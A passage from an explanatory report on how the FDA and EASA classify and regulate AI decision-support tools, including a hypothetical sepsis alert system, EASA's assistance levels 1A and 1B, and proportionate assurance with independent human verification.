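The hypothetical sepsis system would therefore need FDA oversight even if it made no recommendation about antibiotics. Its trend display would analyse patterns from a monitor, and the FDA gives sepsis alarms as an example of a device. The list of evidence might meet the third criterion, but it could fail the fourth because the decision is urgent.

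The FDA is also considering how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency proposed in August to judge risk by how strongly the software directs or replaces the user's action and how much harm a wrong output could do. The proposal treats the form of support as a matter of degree. The discussion paper is not guidance and does not specify how much evidence each risk level would require. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the FDA received more than 500 comments with widely varying advice.

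### European guidance on AI in aviation

EASA separates the two kinds of support more directly in its 2024 concept paper, which builds on the four stages of automation described by Parasuraman and colleagues. Help with gathering and analysing information is level 1A, and help with choosing an action is level 1B. The person keeps full authority at both levels. At level 2 and above, the system can carry out decisions automatically.

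Under this scheme, the marked-up table of airports would probably be level 1A and a recommendation to fly to Casablanca level 1B. A list of several airports would also be level 1B if it supported the choice between them. If one system did both, EASA would place it at the higher level, so adding an optional recommendation can raise the level of the whole system. The higher level also applies when the developer is in doubt.

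In June 2026 EASA (2026) proposed a new version of this guidance that also covers advanced automation, with comments due by August. A separate proposal from November 2025 would set detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's AI Act.

In a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) argues that the effort spent assuring a system's safety should match the risk and how much people rely on it. Under this approach, AI tools used by approved aviation organisations may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their outputs. The experiments with recommendations suggest that regulators should interpret this condition strictly, since someone who only checks an answer for obvious problems has not verified it independently.
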